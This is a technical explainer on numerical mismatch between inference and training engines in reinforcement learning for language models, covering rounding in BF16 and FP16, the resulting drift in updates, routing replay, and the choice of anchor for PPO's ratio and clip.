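Copying the trainer's weights to the sampler removes staleness, but the two engines still give the same tokens different probabilities, mostly because of rounding. These differences are usually tiny but can bias one update after another. In 2025 and 2026, several groups linked them to training collapses that the usual adjustments had not fixed.

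### Why identical weights give different probabilities

A computer stores each number with limited precision and rounds as it calculates, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Language-model training mostly uses bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, because each result rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078.

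The probability of one token depends on a huge number of such sums. The engines calculate them with kernels, small GPU programs for operations such as matrix multiplication, and inference and training engines normally use different kernels. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) gives the example of attention, where common kernels add the same terms in different orders. Some kernels also combine several operations into one, which changes where intermediate results are rounded.

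Numerical mismatch can remain even when both engines use the same kernels. An inference engine generates a response one token at a time, while a trainer processes all its positions in parallel, so the kernels receive inputs of different shapes and may split the sums differently, as Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list further causes, including the number of GPUs that share a layer, the GPU model, and operations whose order of addition varies with how the GPU schedules its threads.

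An inference engine can also give different results for the same prompt, depending on which other requests it is handling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that this happens because batch size affects how kernels split their sums. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that identifies this variation in load as the main reason services give different answers to the same prompt.

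Lower precision widens the gap. Many systems generate text in 8-bit formats (FP8) to save time and memory, but train in BF16. Li, Zhou and Lan measured a numerical mismatch of about 0.02 nats per token with an FP8 sampler and less than 0.001 with a BF16 one. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so 0.02 nats is a difference of about 2% in probability.)

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tracked the gap between the two engines while training Qwen3-1.7B. The average gap was small, but the log-probabilities of some tokens differed by nearly one nat, or a factor of nearly 2.7 in probability. In another example, Qwen3-8B wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers", but at the word "that", the training engine gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

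In mixture-of-experts models, rounding can also change which subnetworks, or experts, process a token when two of them have nearly equal scores. The token then passes through different weights, and the change carries through every later layer.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two engines' logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the differences were small and consistent with BF16 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were also small, but a few were very large, and these became more common as the engines chose different experts at more layers.

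Yu's group also found that the gap hardly depends on how confident the model is when measured in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. But the same gap in log-odds changes an uncertain token's probability much more than a confident token's. If the trainer assigns a token a probability of 0.50 and the sampler assigns it 0.52, the log-odds differ by 0.08 and the ratio of trainer to sampler probability is 0.96. If the trainer assigns 0.99 instead, the same difference in log-odds gives a ratio of about 0.999.

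### Bookkeeping faults

Sampling settings can make the engines disagree even when their arithmetic matches. Under top-p sampling, the inference engine keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability, and rescales their probabilities before drawing. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the limit is 0.9. The engine then draws the first token with probability 0.667. If it returns 0.6, the trainer computes a ratio of 1 when the true ratio is 0.9. Version 1 of vLLM's engine could not return the adjusted probabilities, so Yao and colleagues patched it.

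Converting responses to text can cause another error. If the inference engine returns text, the trainer has to tokenize it again and may produce different tokens. The trainer then calculates probabilities for tokens that the sampler never drew. Li, Zhou and Lan prevent this by passing the original token IDs to the trainer. They also require the sampler to report the distribution it actually drew from.

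They also warn that filtering responses by reward, or postponing long ones, changes the mix of responses in a batch. Correct software settings can remove all these faults, but a real numerical mismatch remains.

### The discovery

In August 2025, Yao and colleagues reported that vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 when FSDP gave them a probability of 0. Their main example was Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model, so expert routing could not have been the cause. Training with only one update per batch was supposed to be on-policy, meaning that the trained policy had drawn its own samples, but the mismatch between the engines made it slightly off-policy.

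Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) described the practical consequences in a September post, *When Speed Kills Stability*. Four of their GRPO runs failed while training Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns with tools. Each step used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 prompts, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The runs learned steadily at first, then their gradients suddenly became enormous and the models collapsed.

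The failures occurred in both nominally on-policy runs, which used all 1,024 responses in one update, and off-policy runs, which used 256 per update. Standard fixes did not help. Because even the simpler on-policy training failed, Liu's group began to suspect the engines rather than the algorithm.

The engines may have caused the four failed runs, but the runs could not establish this because other parts of the complicated tool-using setup might have failed. The group has since revised the post, limiting its claims to the runs that support them and correcting several derivations and readings of figures.

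### How a constant gap biases learning

If every continuation from some prefix has the same advantage, there is nothing to learn at that point, and the expected update should be zero. It is zero when the trained policy draws the samples, because the contributions from different tokens cancel. They no longer cancel if a slightly different policy draws the samples.

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and let the trainer give each a probability of 0.50. The score of a token is the gradient of its log-probability. Measured with respect to the probability of A, the score is $1/0.50=+2$ for A and $-1/0.50=-2$ for B. If the sampler gives A a probability of 0.52, the mean score is

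$$0.52\times2+0.48\times(-2)=0.08.$$

With an advantage of +1 everywhere, training raises the probability of A although A is no better than B. Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift. With $u$ for the score, $A$ for the advantage and $\mu$ for the sampler, they split the expected update at a prefix into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[A\,u]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[A]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[u]}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(A,u)}_{\text{learning signal}}.$$

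The covariance depends on which tokens lead to better rewards. Drift depends only on the average advantage, and pulls the trainer toward the sampler when that average is positive. If the sampler were fixed, this would be fairly harmless, because the trainer's probability for A would stop at 0.52. But the sampler then receives the new weights. If rounding still adds 0.02, the sampler's probability for A becomes 0.54, and drift pulls the trainer toward that value.

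This argument holds only if the rounding errors have a consistent direction, because errors that changed sign at random from one batch to the next would largely cancel.

GRPO's group comparison reduces drift but does not eliminate it, because the advantages in a group sum to zero for the prompt as a whole but not at every prefix. The expected advantage is positive after a promising first step, so drift pulls the trainer toward the sampler, and negative after a mistake, so drift pushes the trainer away. Drift therefore occurs at the same prefixes from which the model has the most to learn.

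Marek and Ryabinin tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown with a sampler whose weights they had slightly perturbed. When the sampler received new weights after every step, training was least stable with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and most stable with group-centred rewards. The drift account predicts this, because with rewards of 1 and 0 the average is never negative and the trainer always moves toward the sampler. When the sampler never received new weights, only the 1-and-0 rewards were stable. That fits the account too, since the trainer was then imitating a fixed target. (They attribute the failure of the other rewards in that setting to a separate problem, that negative rewards can push log-probabilities down without limit.)

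Removing drift also restored performance in experiments by Li, Zhou and Lan. With an FP8 sampler and an ordinary policy gradient, Qwen3-0.6B reached 26.4% on Countdown after 40 updates. It reached 46.5% with score centering, which removes drift, the same as when trained on fresh BF16 samples. Weighting by importance ratios gave 43.2%.

A numerical mismatch doesn't always visibly harm training. When Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, with only mild rounding in the sampler, an uncorrected policy gradient was stable for 800 steps and performed about as well as the corrected versions. Correction helped more as they made the rounding coarser.

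### Training with a mismatch-free engine

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* isolates the effect of numerical mismatch by removing the mismatch and keeping everything else the same. It uses VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities match those of the FSDP trainer bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code as the trainer, and its kernels add numbers in a fixed order.

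The first comparison used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so there was no staleness or clipping. With vLLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until step 280, after which its reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 in training and from 0.293 to 0.067 on AIME 2024. With VeXact, the same model kept improving and reached 0.753 in training and 0.534 on AIME 2024. The dense Qwen3-1.7B was also much more stable with VeXact.

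The second comparison used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, with four updates per batch, on the 1,460 solvable problems that Qi's group had used to test clipping. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, it fell to about 0.4, whether the trainer or the sampler computed the denominator of the clipped ratio. The run with trainer denominators partly recovered, then collapsed to nearly zero after about 1,665 steps. Training with VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds and with a Llama 3.2 model.

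Since only the engine differed, these comparisons are good evidence that numerical mismatch can cause a collapse by itself. They cover only mathematics problems and don't establish how large a mismatch training can tolerate.

The paper also checked whether updates moved token probabilities in the intended direction. Over the first ten steps on GSM8K, 17.3% of the probability changes with vLLM had the opposite sign to the token's advantage, compared with none for VeXact. The zero is surprising because an update that helps one token often changes the probabilities of others.

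### Does the gap grow during training?

Li, Zhou and Lan treat numerical mismatch as a nearly constant offset. In their FP8 runs, it stayed near 0.02 nats per token for all 40 updates on both Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. Over a long response the offset added up to 8.9 nats, a factor of about 7,300, but this total also didn't grow. When they combined an FP8 sampler with stale weights, the mismatch from staleness grew while the numerical part stayed the same size. On this account, numerical mismatch biases each update by about the same amount and isn't part of the feedback loop that makes staleness dangerous.

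In longer runs, however, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the mismatch grew before collapse in every algorithm that eventually collapsed, and stayed bounded in stable runs. In the runs that collapsed, the differences became as extreme as those Yao's group had seen, with one engine's probability near 1 and the other's near 0.

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the growth in the mismatch is an optimization problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems and measured the difference between the engines' log-probabilities for whole responses. The difference rose sharply around step 300, when validation accuracy collapsed. The gradients had also been getting larger, which they interpret as growing noise.

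Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small. If the mismatch came only from a fixed level of rounding, the learning rate should not have mattered. The group suggests that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where the model is more sensitive to small numerical changes, but did not test this and calls it an open question.

Response length accounts for part of such a rise. The paper's indicator adds up log-probabilities over a response, so longer responses can increase it even when the gap per token is constant. In these runs, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. The mismatch rose some 200 steps later, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

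The short and long runs are compatible. Forty updates may be too few for the weights to reach a sensitive region. The FP8 gap was also at least 20 times the BF16 gap, so it could have hidden a small increase. A constant gap early in training is therefore weak evidence that the gap will stay constant.

It is less clear whether growth in the numerical gap between the engines causes the collapse or results from it. VeXact prevented the collapse by removing the gap, and a lower learning rate kept the gap from growing. Both results are consistent with a feedback loop in which the gap biases the updates and the updates make the model more sensitive to rounding, which widens the gap.

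*Beyond Precision* counters the growth with a learning-rate schedule. The rate starts at $10^{-6}$ and halves at fixed intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. The interval is 1.8 times the step at which response length surges, so a surge at step 100 puts the first halving at step 180. The paper bases the interval on this surge rather than on the number of passes over the data because a run on a quarter of the problems collapsed no sooner than a run on all of them.

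On Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, the schedule kept the mismatch small and raised the best validation accuracy. It needs no extra computation, but it slows later learning, and the factor of 1.8 was chosen empirically.

### Changing the number format

Importance weights can correct the gradient for a numerical gap between the engines, but they do not remove the gap. Developers then deploy the model on an inference engine that differs slightly from the one they optimized it for. Removing the gap at its source also avoids this deployment mismatch.

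Qi, Liu and colleagues propose replacing BF16 with FP16, an older 16-bit format. The formats divide their bits differently:

| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for range | 8 | 5 |
| Bits for precision | 7 | 10 |
| Next number above 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
| Largest number | about $3.4\times10^{38}$ | about 66,000 |

FP16 is eight times as precise as BF16. In a comparison of the inference and training engines on responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

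On the 1,460 solvable problems, GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% accuracy with one training library and 84% with another, then deteriorated. The best correction in BF16, masking whole responses, was stable and reached 95%. In FP16, a plain importance-weighted policy gradient reached 99%, and the choice of algorithm made little difference.

FP16 training was also more stable than BF16 training on other models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. BF16 training became unstable after about 150 steps on OctoThinker-3B, and after about 600 steps on a Qwen model in a run that trained only a small set of added weights. FP16 training remained stable in both cases.

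FP16 runs as fast as BF16, but its range is narrower, so small gradients can round to zero. Engineers prevent this by multiplying the loss by a large factor and dividing the gradients by the same factor afterwards. When training is spread across many GPUs, this scaling requires a synchronized check for overflow before each update. Qi, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that overflow may be harder to manage in extremely large models.

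The group also tried 32-bit inference with BF16 training, which was fully stable but made generation nearly three times slower. Raising precision on only one side does not reliably reduce the mismatch. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) found that calculating in 32-bit brought one model, Jais, much closer to a BF16 reference, but concluded that higher precision is not a safe default for matching such a reference. The reference contains BF16's rounding errors, so a more accurate result is not necessarily closer to it.

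FP16 has not worked everywhere either. *Beyond Precision* reports that changing precision did not prevent collapse in its tests. Finer rounding makes the initial gap between the engines smaller, but if training makes the model more sensitive to rounding, even a small gap may eventually become large.

### A 32-bit output layer

MiniMax-M1 uses a remedy that requires less computation. It keeps most of the model in 16 bits and calculates only the output layer, which produces the logits, in 32 bits.

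A 32-bit output layer removes only the differences that arise in that layer, not those passed on from earlier layers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared BF16 and FP16 outputs of TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 prompts. In 30 of them, the outputs diverged because of a close decision at the output layer, and using a 32-bit layer made the outputs match in 22 of those 30. Qi, Liu and colleagues cite the experience of Yao's and Liu's groups as evidence that a 32-bit output layer is not enough to prevent training collapse.

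### Batch-invariant kernels

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. They replace the standard kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and a normalization step. The company demonstrated them with Qwen3-8B running in vLLM, and LMSYS built on this work to add a deterministic mode to SGLang.

Such kernels make an inference engine's results consistent, but those results can still differ from the trainer's. To remove the mismatch completely, both engines must perform the same operations in the same order. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrated an exact match between vLLM inference and TorchTitan training for Qwen3-1.7B, and VeXact achieves one with FSDP.

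Making the inference and training engines compute identical results slows generation and takes a lot of engineering. Kernels built for speed change how they divide the work as batch sizes change, while a batch-invariant kernel has to divide it the same way even when another arrangement would use the GPU better. Engineers also have to keep the two engines aligned as models and hardware change. Even with identical arithmetic, an asynchronous system would still need protection against rollouts from older versions of the policy.

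### Routing replay

In mixture-of-experts models, developers can remove much of the gap through routing replay, which makes the trainer use experts that an earlier pass selected. The first form, vanilla routing replay (R2), records the experts that the training engine selects at the old weights and reuses them for every update on that batch, even if the current weights would select others. This prevents changes of expert from adding to staleness, but the inference engine may have used different experts.

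In the second form, rollout routing replay (R3), the trainer reuses the experts that the inference engine chose when generating the response. This reduces both numerical mismatch and staleness. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced R3 and identified differences in expert selection between the two engines as the main source of instability in mixture-of-experts models.

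Zheng and colleagues point out that replay has a theoretical drawback, because the trainer optimizes a policy with fixed experts while the deployed model selects its own. R2 leaves the policy unchanged in the first update on a batch, since the current weights are still the old ones and would select the same experts, whereas R3 changes the policy from the first update.

R3 slows training because it has to record the selected experts for each token at each mixture-of-experts layer and transfer them to the trainer. The size of the slowdown depends on the software. *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system of the same name, measured a 32% increase in step time with R3 in verl, but only 1.9% in Relax, which moves the transfer off the critical path. R3 reduced the gap in log-probabilities by about 38% in both systems. Rewards followed the same course with and without R3, which suggests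 that the original gap was not yet limiting learning in those runs.

### The Qwen team's runs

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested replay under harder conditions. They started with a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and 4,096 mathematics problems with checked answers. They sampled in FP8 and trained in BF16 to make the numerical mismatch large, and allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens. Each update used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 prompts, and took five to six GPU-hours. They evaluated the model by averaging its results over 32 attempts at each of 90 competition problems.

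All the main runs used a simple policy gradient with token-level importance weights capped at 5. With one update per batch, this trained stably. Removing the correction for numerical mismatch caused a rapid collapse, and adding R3 did not prevent it. R3 reduced the measured mismatch but did not improve results, even with the correction in place. The paper that introduced R3 had found a benefit in on-policy training. Zheng's group suggests that the earlier paper's runs, which lasted at most 180 steps and used BF16 inference, were too short and too easy to expose the problem.

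The team then made several updates per batch by collecting more responses before training:

| Updates per batch | Responses per batch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | Training collapsed early without clipping or without replay. R2 did better than R3. |
| 4 | 4,096 | Training again collapsed early without clipping or without replay. R3 did better than R2. |
| 8 | 8,192 | R3 did better than R2. |

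With the larger batches, R2 could not keep training stable, and its best score before collapse was slightly below R3's. Zheng and colleagues suggest that R3's change to the policy does more harm than good with few updates, and that its closer match to the sampler matters more with many.

These runs support using clipping and replay together, but they cannot show how much of R3's advantage comes from reducing numerical mismatch, because R3 also limits staleness. Once training was stable, runs reached similar peak scores with one update per batch or several.

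## Which policy the ratio and the clip should refer to

PPO's ratio has two uses. It weights tokens from an older policy so that they can be used in place of tokens from the current one, and it gives the clip a measure of how far each token's probability has moved. The original algorithm uses a single old policy for both. In language-model training, at least three policies could fill that role, and the choice determines which part of the gap between trainer and sampler the clip can limit.

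### Three possible anchors

The clip can measure how far the policy has moved from any of three anchors. The reported anchor uses the probabilities that the inference engine reported when it drew the tokens. The recomputed anchor uses the training engine's probabilities at the sampler's weights. The batch anchor uses the training engine's probabilities just before the current batch.

In the earlier example, the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the training engine gave it 0.48 at the same weights. Suppose later updates have raised this to 0.58 before the current batch and 0.59 during it. For a positive advantage and a clip at 0.2, the three anchors give:

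| Anchor | Its probability | Ratio | What the ratio includes | Clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 0.50 | 1.18 | numerical mismatch and staleness | allows |
| Recomputed | 0.48 | 1.23 | staleness only | blocks |
| Batch | 0.58 | 1.02 | change within this batch | allows |

The recomputed and batch anchors are the same policy if the sampler receives new weights before every round of sampling, but they differ once it samples with older weights.

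### Decoupled PPO

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, gave the two uses of the ratio to separate policies. With $\pi_{\text{anc}}$ for the anchor, their decoupled objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{anc}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}\,\min\left(r_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_t\right)\right],\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{anc}}}.$$

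Where the clip does not act on a token, the anchor cancels and leaves the full importance ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu_{\text{old}}$, so the anchor affects only which tokens the clip stops.

Hilton's group wanted training to behave the same way at different batch sizes. In ordinary PPO, collecting less data per round makes the old policy more recent, so the clip lets the policy change faster. Separating the policy used for clipping from the one that collected the data lets engineers hold the clipping policy's age constant, which the group did with a moving average of recent weights.

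In a test of this idea, agents trained on 16 video games, and each batch of data was used only after a set number of rounds. Using a recent policy for both the weight and the clip made training highly unstable, even at short delays. Using the sampler for both slowed learning at short delays but was steadier when the data were very stale. The decoupled version, which used the sampler for the weight and a recent policy for the clip, lost little performance at delays of up to about eight rounds.

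Hilton and colleagues concluded that distance from the sampling policy does not matter, provided the policy being trained stays close to some recent policy and so does not change too fast. That contradicts the trust-region argument, in which the surrogate is accurate only near the sampling policy. Their own results at long delays also count against the general claim.

### The options in verl

Li's document for the verl library presents two modes as correct. In decoupled mode, the training engine recomputes the batch's token probabilities in an extra pass before the first update. These probabilities become the anchor, and a separate weight corrects for the difference between the anchor and the sampler. Bypass mode skips the pass and uses the probabilities the sampler reported as the anchor. The clipped ratio then already has the sampler in its denominator, so a separate weight would apply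 the correction twice.

The mistake described earlier, treating recomputed probabilities as if they came from the sampler, amounts to decoupled mode without the weight.

The extra pass uses the trainer's current weights, so it gives the recomputed anchor when the sampler is fresh and the batch anchor when the sampler is stale. The code is the same in both cases, and so is the name "old policy".

### A stale sampler in the two-token example

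Suppose the sampler in the two-token example stays at $p=0.4$ while training continues. The anchor is the trainer's policy before each batch, and nothing corrects for the sampler.

In the sampler's data, an A earns a reward with probability 0.6 and a B with probability 0.4. Against the average reward of 0.48, their advantages are +0.12 and −0.08. At the start of each batch every clipped ratio is one, so the expected gradient over both positions is

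$$2\left[\frac{0.4\times0.12}{p}+\frac{0.6\times0.08}{1-p}\right]=\frac{0.096}{p(1-p)}.$$

This is positive for every $p$, so training drives $p$ to 1, where the model always writes "AA" and the true reward is zero. At $p=0.9$ the expected gradient is +1.07, while the slope of the true reward is −1.6.

The clip does not prevent this, because its range moves with the anchor. If the optimizer reaches the peak of the clipped objective in each batch, the policy moves as follows:

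| Batches | $p$ | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.395 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.287 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.132 |

If the anchor stays at the sampler's weights, the clipped objective peaks at $p=0.48$ in every batch. Training stops near there, with a true reward of 0.499.

Adding decoupled PPO's token weight does not fix the batch anchor. A token weight does not correct for the rest of the response, so the gradient is still positive. It becomes 0.4 at every $p$, which is the slope of the original surrogate.

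Real systems refresh the sampler, which limits how far the policy can drift from it. If each batch can raise a token's probability by 20%, four batches can raise it by a factor of 2.1 and eight by a factor of 4.3. A batch anchor can work when the sampler is only a few batches behind or the steps are much smaller than the clip allows. This fits AReaL's results, in which a recent anchor still worked at lags of up to eight batches.

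### Moving only the anchor

Qi and colleagues ran the test that best isolates the anchor's effect, comparing the reported and recomputed anchors on the 1,460 solvable problems. All their methods computed the importance weight relative to the sampler, so changing the anchor changed only which tokens the mask blocked.

DPPO was stable with the reported anchor. When Qi's group switched it to the recomputed anchor, the gap between the engines grew and performance collapsed. The loose mask with a threshold of 0.5 also failed with the recomputed anchor, as did MiniRL, the Qwen team's method, which bases its PPO-style clip on recomputed probabilities.

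The recomputed anchor leaves out the mismatch between the inference and training engines. Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.9, the training engine gives it 0.3 at the same weights, and the token's advantage is negative. The ratio to the recomputed anchor is one, so the update goes ahead and pushes the training engine's probability even further below the inference engine's. The importance weight of one third shrinks this update but does not stop it. Relative to the reported anchor, the probability has already fallen by 0.6, so the loose mask blocks the update.

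The reported anchor also avoids the extra pass, which Qi and colleagues estimate takes about 25% of training compute. However, rounding differences alone can move the ratio toward or past the clip's limit. If the engine reports a probability of 0.010 for a rare token and the trainer computes 0.013, the ratio is 1.3 before any update, and PPO's clip blocks an update that would raise the token's probability, even though training has not yet changed it. DPPO largely avoids this because it would measure the difference as 0.003.

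The reported anchor does not always prevent failure. In the zero-mismatch study described earlier, GRPO with vLLM failed on the same problems whichever engine supplied the ratio's denominator.

### Corrections for 8-bit and stale samplers

Li, Zhou and Lan tested whether the best correction depends on the source of the gap. In the 40-step Countdown runs described earlier, they trained Qwen3-0.6B with an 8-bit sampler, a BF16 sampler that kept its initial weights, or one that was both 8-bit and stale.

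Their main measure is the KL divergence between each trained model and one trained on fresh BF16 samples, averaged over a fixed set of prefixes that the initial model wrote. Two runs on fresh samples also diverge somewhat, because sampling is random. The average divergence between such runs is the noise floor, and they report every result as a multiple of it. A value of 1 means that a corrected run was as close to a run on fresh samples as another such run would be.

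The table gives this deviation after 40 steps, with accuracy on test problems in brackets. Each figure averages three runs.

| Method | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler | 8-bit and stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 12.7 (26.4%) | 345 (0.2%) | 107 (0.2%) |
| PPO without its clip | 336 (0.0%) | 534 (0.0%) | not run |
| PPO, batch anchor | 14.3 (26.2%) | 699 (0.0%) | not run |
| Importance weighting | 0.74 (43.2%) | 4.50 (20.9%) | 3.91 (27.1%) |
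| Score centering | 0.80 (46.5%) | 31.7 (12.2%) | 28.1 (18.4%) |
| Importance weighting with centering | 1.11 (46.0%) | 2.10 (32.0%) | 2.61 (30.5%) |
| Combined correction | not run | 1.93 (31.7%) | 2.17 (30.3%) |

The untrained model solved 8.2% of the problems, and training on fresh samples raised this to 46.5%.

With the 8-bit sampler, PPO's clip undid most of the harm from making four updates per batch, reducing the deviation from 336 to 14.3. The ordinary policy gradient ended with about the same deviation when making one update per batch. The clip did not remove the drift caused by numerical mismatch, and it did not help at all with the stale sampler.

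Most of the difference between PPO's 699 and the combined correction's 1.93 comes from correcting for the sampler, and little comes from the anchor. The combined correction measures its clip from the sampler's weights, but PPO also differed in making four updates per batch instead of one and in having no importance weight for the sampler and no centering. The ordinary policy gradient made one update per batch, had no clip, and still reached 345. Importance weighting with centering also had no clip or anchor, and it reached 2.10. Li, Zhou and Lan did not run PPO with only the anchor changed to the sampler's weights, which would have separated these effects.

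The gap between 2.10 and 1.93 is too small to rank the two best methods. Averaging the ratios from the individual runs, instead of dividing the average divergences, reverses their order. Both methods finished well below the 46.5% from fresh samples, so a small deviation on the initial model's prefixes does not guarantee equal performance on the trained model's own responses.

According to Li, Zhou and Lan, PPO survived staleness but collapsed under quantization in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, the reverse of the pattern here. They attribute the difference to the anchor, the policy from which the clip is measured. A clip measured from the sampler's weights limits staleness but not numerical mismatch, because the ratio doesn't include the mismatch. A clip measured from the batch limits neither staleness nor mismatch.

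### The discrepancy-lag correction

The combined correction in the table is the discrepancy-lag correction (DLC). It treats numerical mismatch and staleness separately, on the grounds that the first stays roughly constant while the second feeds on itself. One training step goes as follows:

1. The sampler generates responses and records its probabilities for each drawn token and for the 128 most likely tokens at that position.
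2. The training engine runs the same responses through the sampler's weights. This separates the numerical mismatch from the staleness.
3. The trainer weights each token by its staleness factor, $r_t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, and applies PPO's clip at 0.2. It also drops tokens with negative advantage whose factor exceeds 3, which PPO would let through.
4. At each position, the trainer subtracts the average weighted gradient that the sampler's distribution would produce. This is score centering, applied after the weight and the clip.
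5. The optimizer makes one update.
6. If the effective sample size of the staleness factors was below one half, the system copies the trainer's weights to the sampler.

With $u$ for the gradient of a token's log-probability and $m$ equal to 1 for tokens that the clip keeps and 0 for the rest, the update is

$$\sum_t\hat A_t\left(m_t r_t u_t-\sum_v\mu_{\text{old}}(v)\,m_v r_v u_v\right).$$

The inner sum runs over the vocabulary, and DLC estimates the contribution of tokens outside the 128 recorded ones. If every token at a position has the same advantage, the expected update is zero, as it would be with fresh samples, except for the error in that estimate.

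DLC reduces to score centering when the sampler has the current weights, because the staleness factor is then one. If the two engines agree exactly and the clip is inactive, the centering term is zero and DLC reduces to PPO anchored to the sampler's weights.

The last step was essential on Qwen3-1.7B. Without it, two of three runs finished less accurate than the untrained model, even though they kept the clip, its anchor and the centering. Runs that included the step each needed to copy the weights only once in 40 steps, and their accuracy averaged 51.9%, against 57.6% for training on fresh samples. The other safeguards act only on tokens that the sampler draws, so they cannot correct the policy on tokens that a stale sampler rarely draws.

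On Qwen3-8B, with one run per method, DLC reached 49.6%. Importance weighting with centering did slightly better at 51.8%, while PPO with a batch anchor reached 20.7%. DLC is also slow. On Qwen3-1.7B a step took 113 seconds, against 53 for importance weighting, and the extra pass accounted for 54 of them. (About 19 of those seconds came from a redundant calculation in the implementation.)

### When the sampler's weights are gone

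An asynchronous trainer may have overwritten the sampler's weights by the time a long response arrives, and one response may contain tokens from several versions. The recomputed anchor is then unavailable unless the system has prepared for it. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, describe three ways to keep it:

- The system can save each version of the weights and reload the right one. For a 30-billion-parameter model, this took 76 GB of CPU memory and 150 seconds of extra time.
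- A separate copy of the model can compute the old probabilities while training continues. This shortened the training stage by 7% with one division of the hardware and lengthened it by 7% with another.
- The system can pause generation before each update and compute the probabilities while it still has the weights. This needs no stored versions but interrupts every unfinished response.

They favour recomputing because the two parts of the gap need different limits. The part of the ratio that comes from rounding errors should stay close to one in both directions, whereas PPO's clip is one-sided and has to leave room for learning. A single threshold on the combined ratio has to be a compromise between the two.

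Guan's group compared exact recomputation with using a later, still-available version of the weights as the anchor. They trained 4- and 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on tasks such as customer service, with the sampler at most three versions behind. Exact recomputation scored higher on all five test sets for both models. The gain in average success ranged from 0.25 points on telecom tasks to 16 points on in-store tasks, both with the larger model. Changing the anchor also changed which tokens a separate mismatch filter removed, so the clip may not account for the whole gain.

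A faster substitute for exact recomputation is a moving average of recent weights, adjusted so that their average age falls near the middle of the range of lags. The trainer resets the average to the current weights when too many tokens are filtered out or clipped. Its results came close to those of exact recomputation on most tests, and for the larger model it added 34 seconds instead of 150.

Interpolating between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities takes even less compute, but Guan and colleagues prove that it only changes the width of the clip. With an anchor halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, the clipped ratio is the square root of the full ratio, so limiting it to 1.2 limits the full ratio to 1.44.

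### Reconciling the results

The sharpest disagreement is between Qi's group, for whom the recomputed anchor failed, and the Qwen team, whose runs with it were stable. The Qwen team capped its importance weights at 5 and added routing replay when it made several updates per batch. Its runs with one update per batch are not evidence for the anchor, because the clip never acts in them. In its runs with several updates, replay reduced the differences in expert choice that the clip would have missed.

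The Qwen team also trained a much larger model and used about eight times as many responses per update, so its gradients were probably less noisy. Its 8-bit sampler was less precise than the BF16 one in Qi's runs, so a larger initial rounding error cannot explain why only Qi's runs failed.

Li, Zhou and Lan trained a smaller model for only 40 steps, using plain stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01. Their learning rate and the number of steps before failure are not comparable with figures for Adam-type optimizers. Forty steps may also be too few for numerical mismatch to grow.

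The explanation that best fits these results is that a clip can limit only the part of the gap that its ratio includes, so something else has to control the rest. In Qi's experiment, the recomputed anchor left numerical mismatch outside the clip, and the importance weight alone did not control it. The Qwen team also left the mismatch outside the clip, but used replay and larger batches. Li, Zhou and Lan's PPO left staleness outside both the clip and the weight, and failed within 40 steps. Hilton's group and AReaL left staleness outside the clip but corrected for it with a weight, which worked while the lag was moderate.

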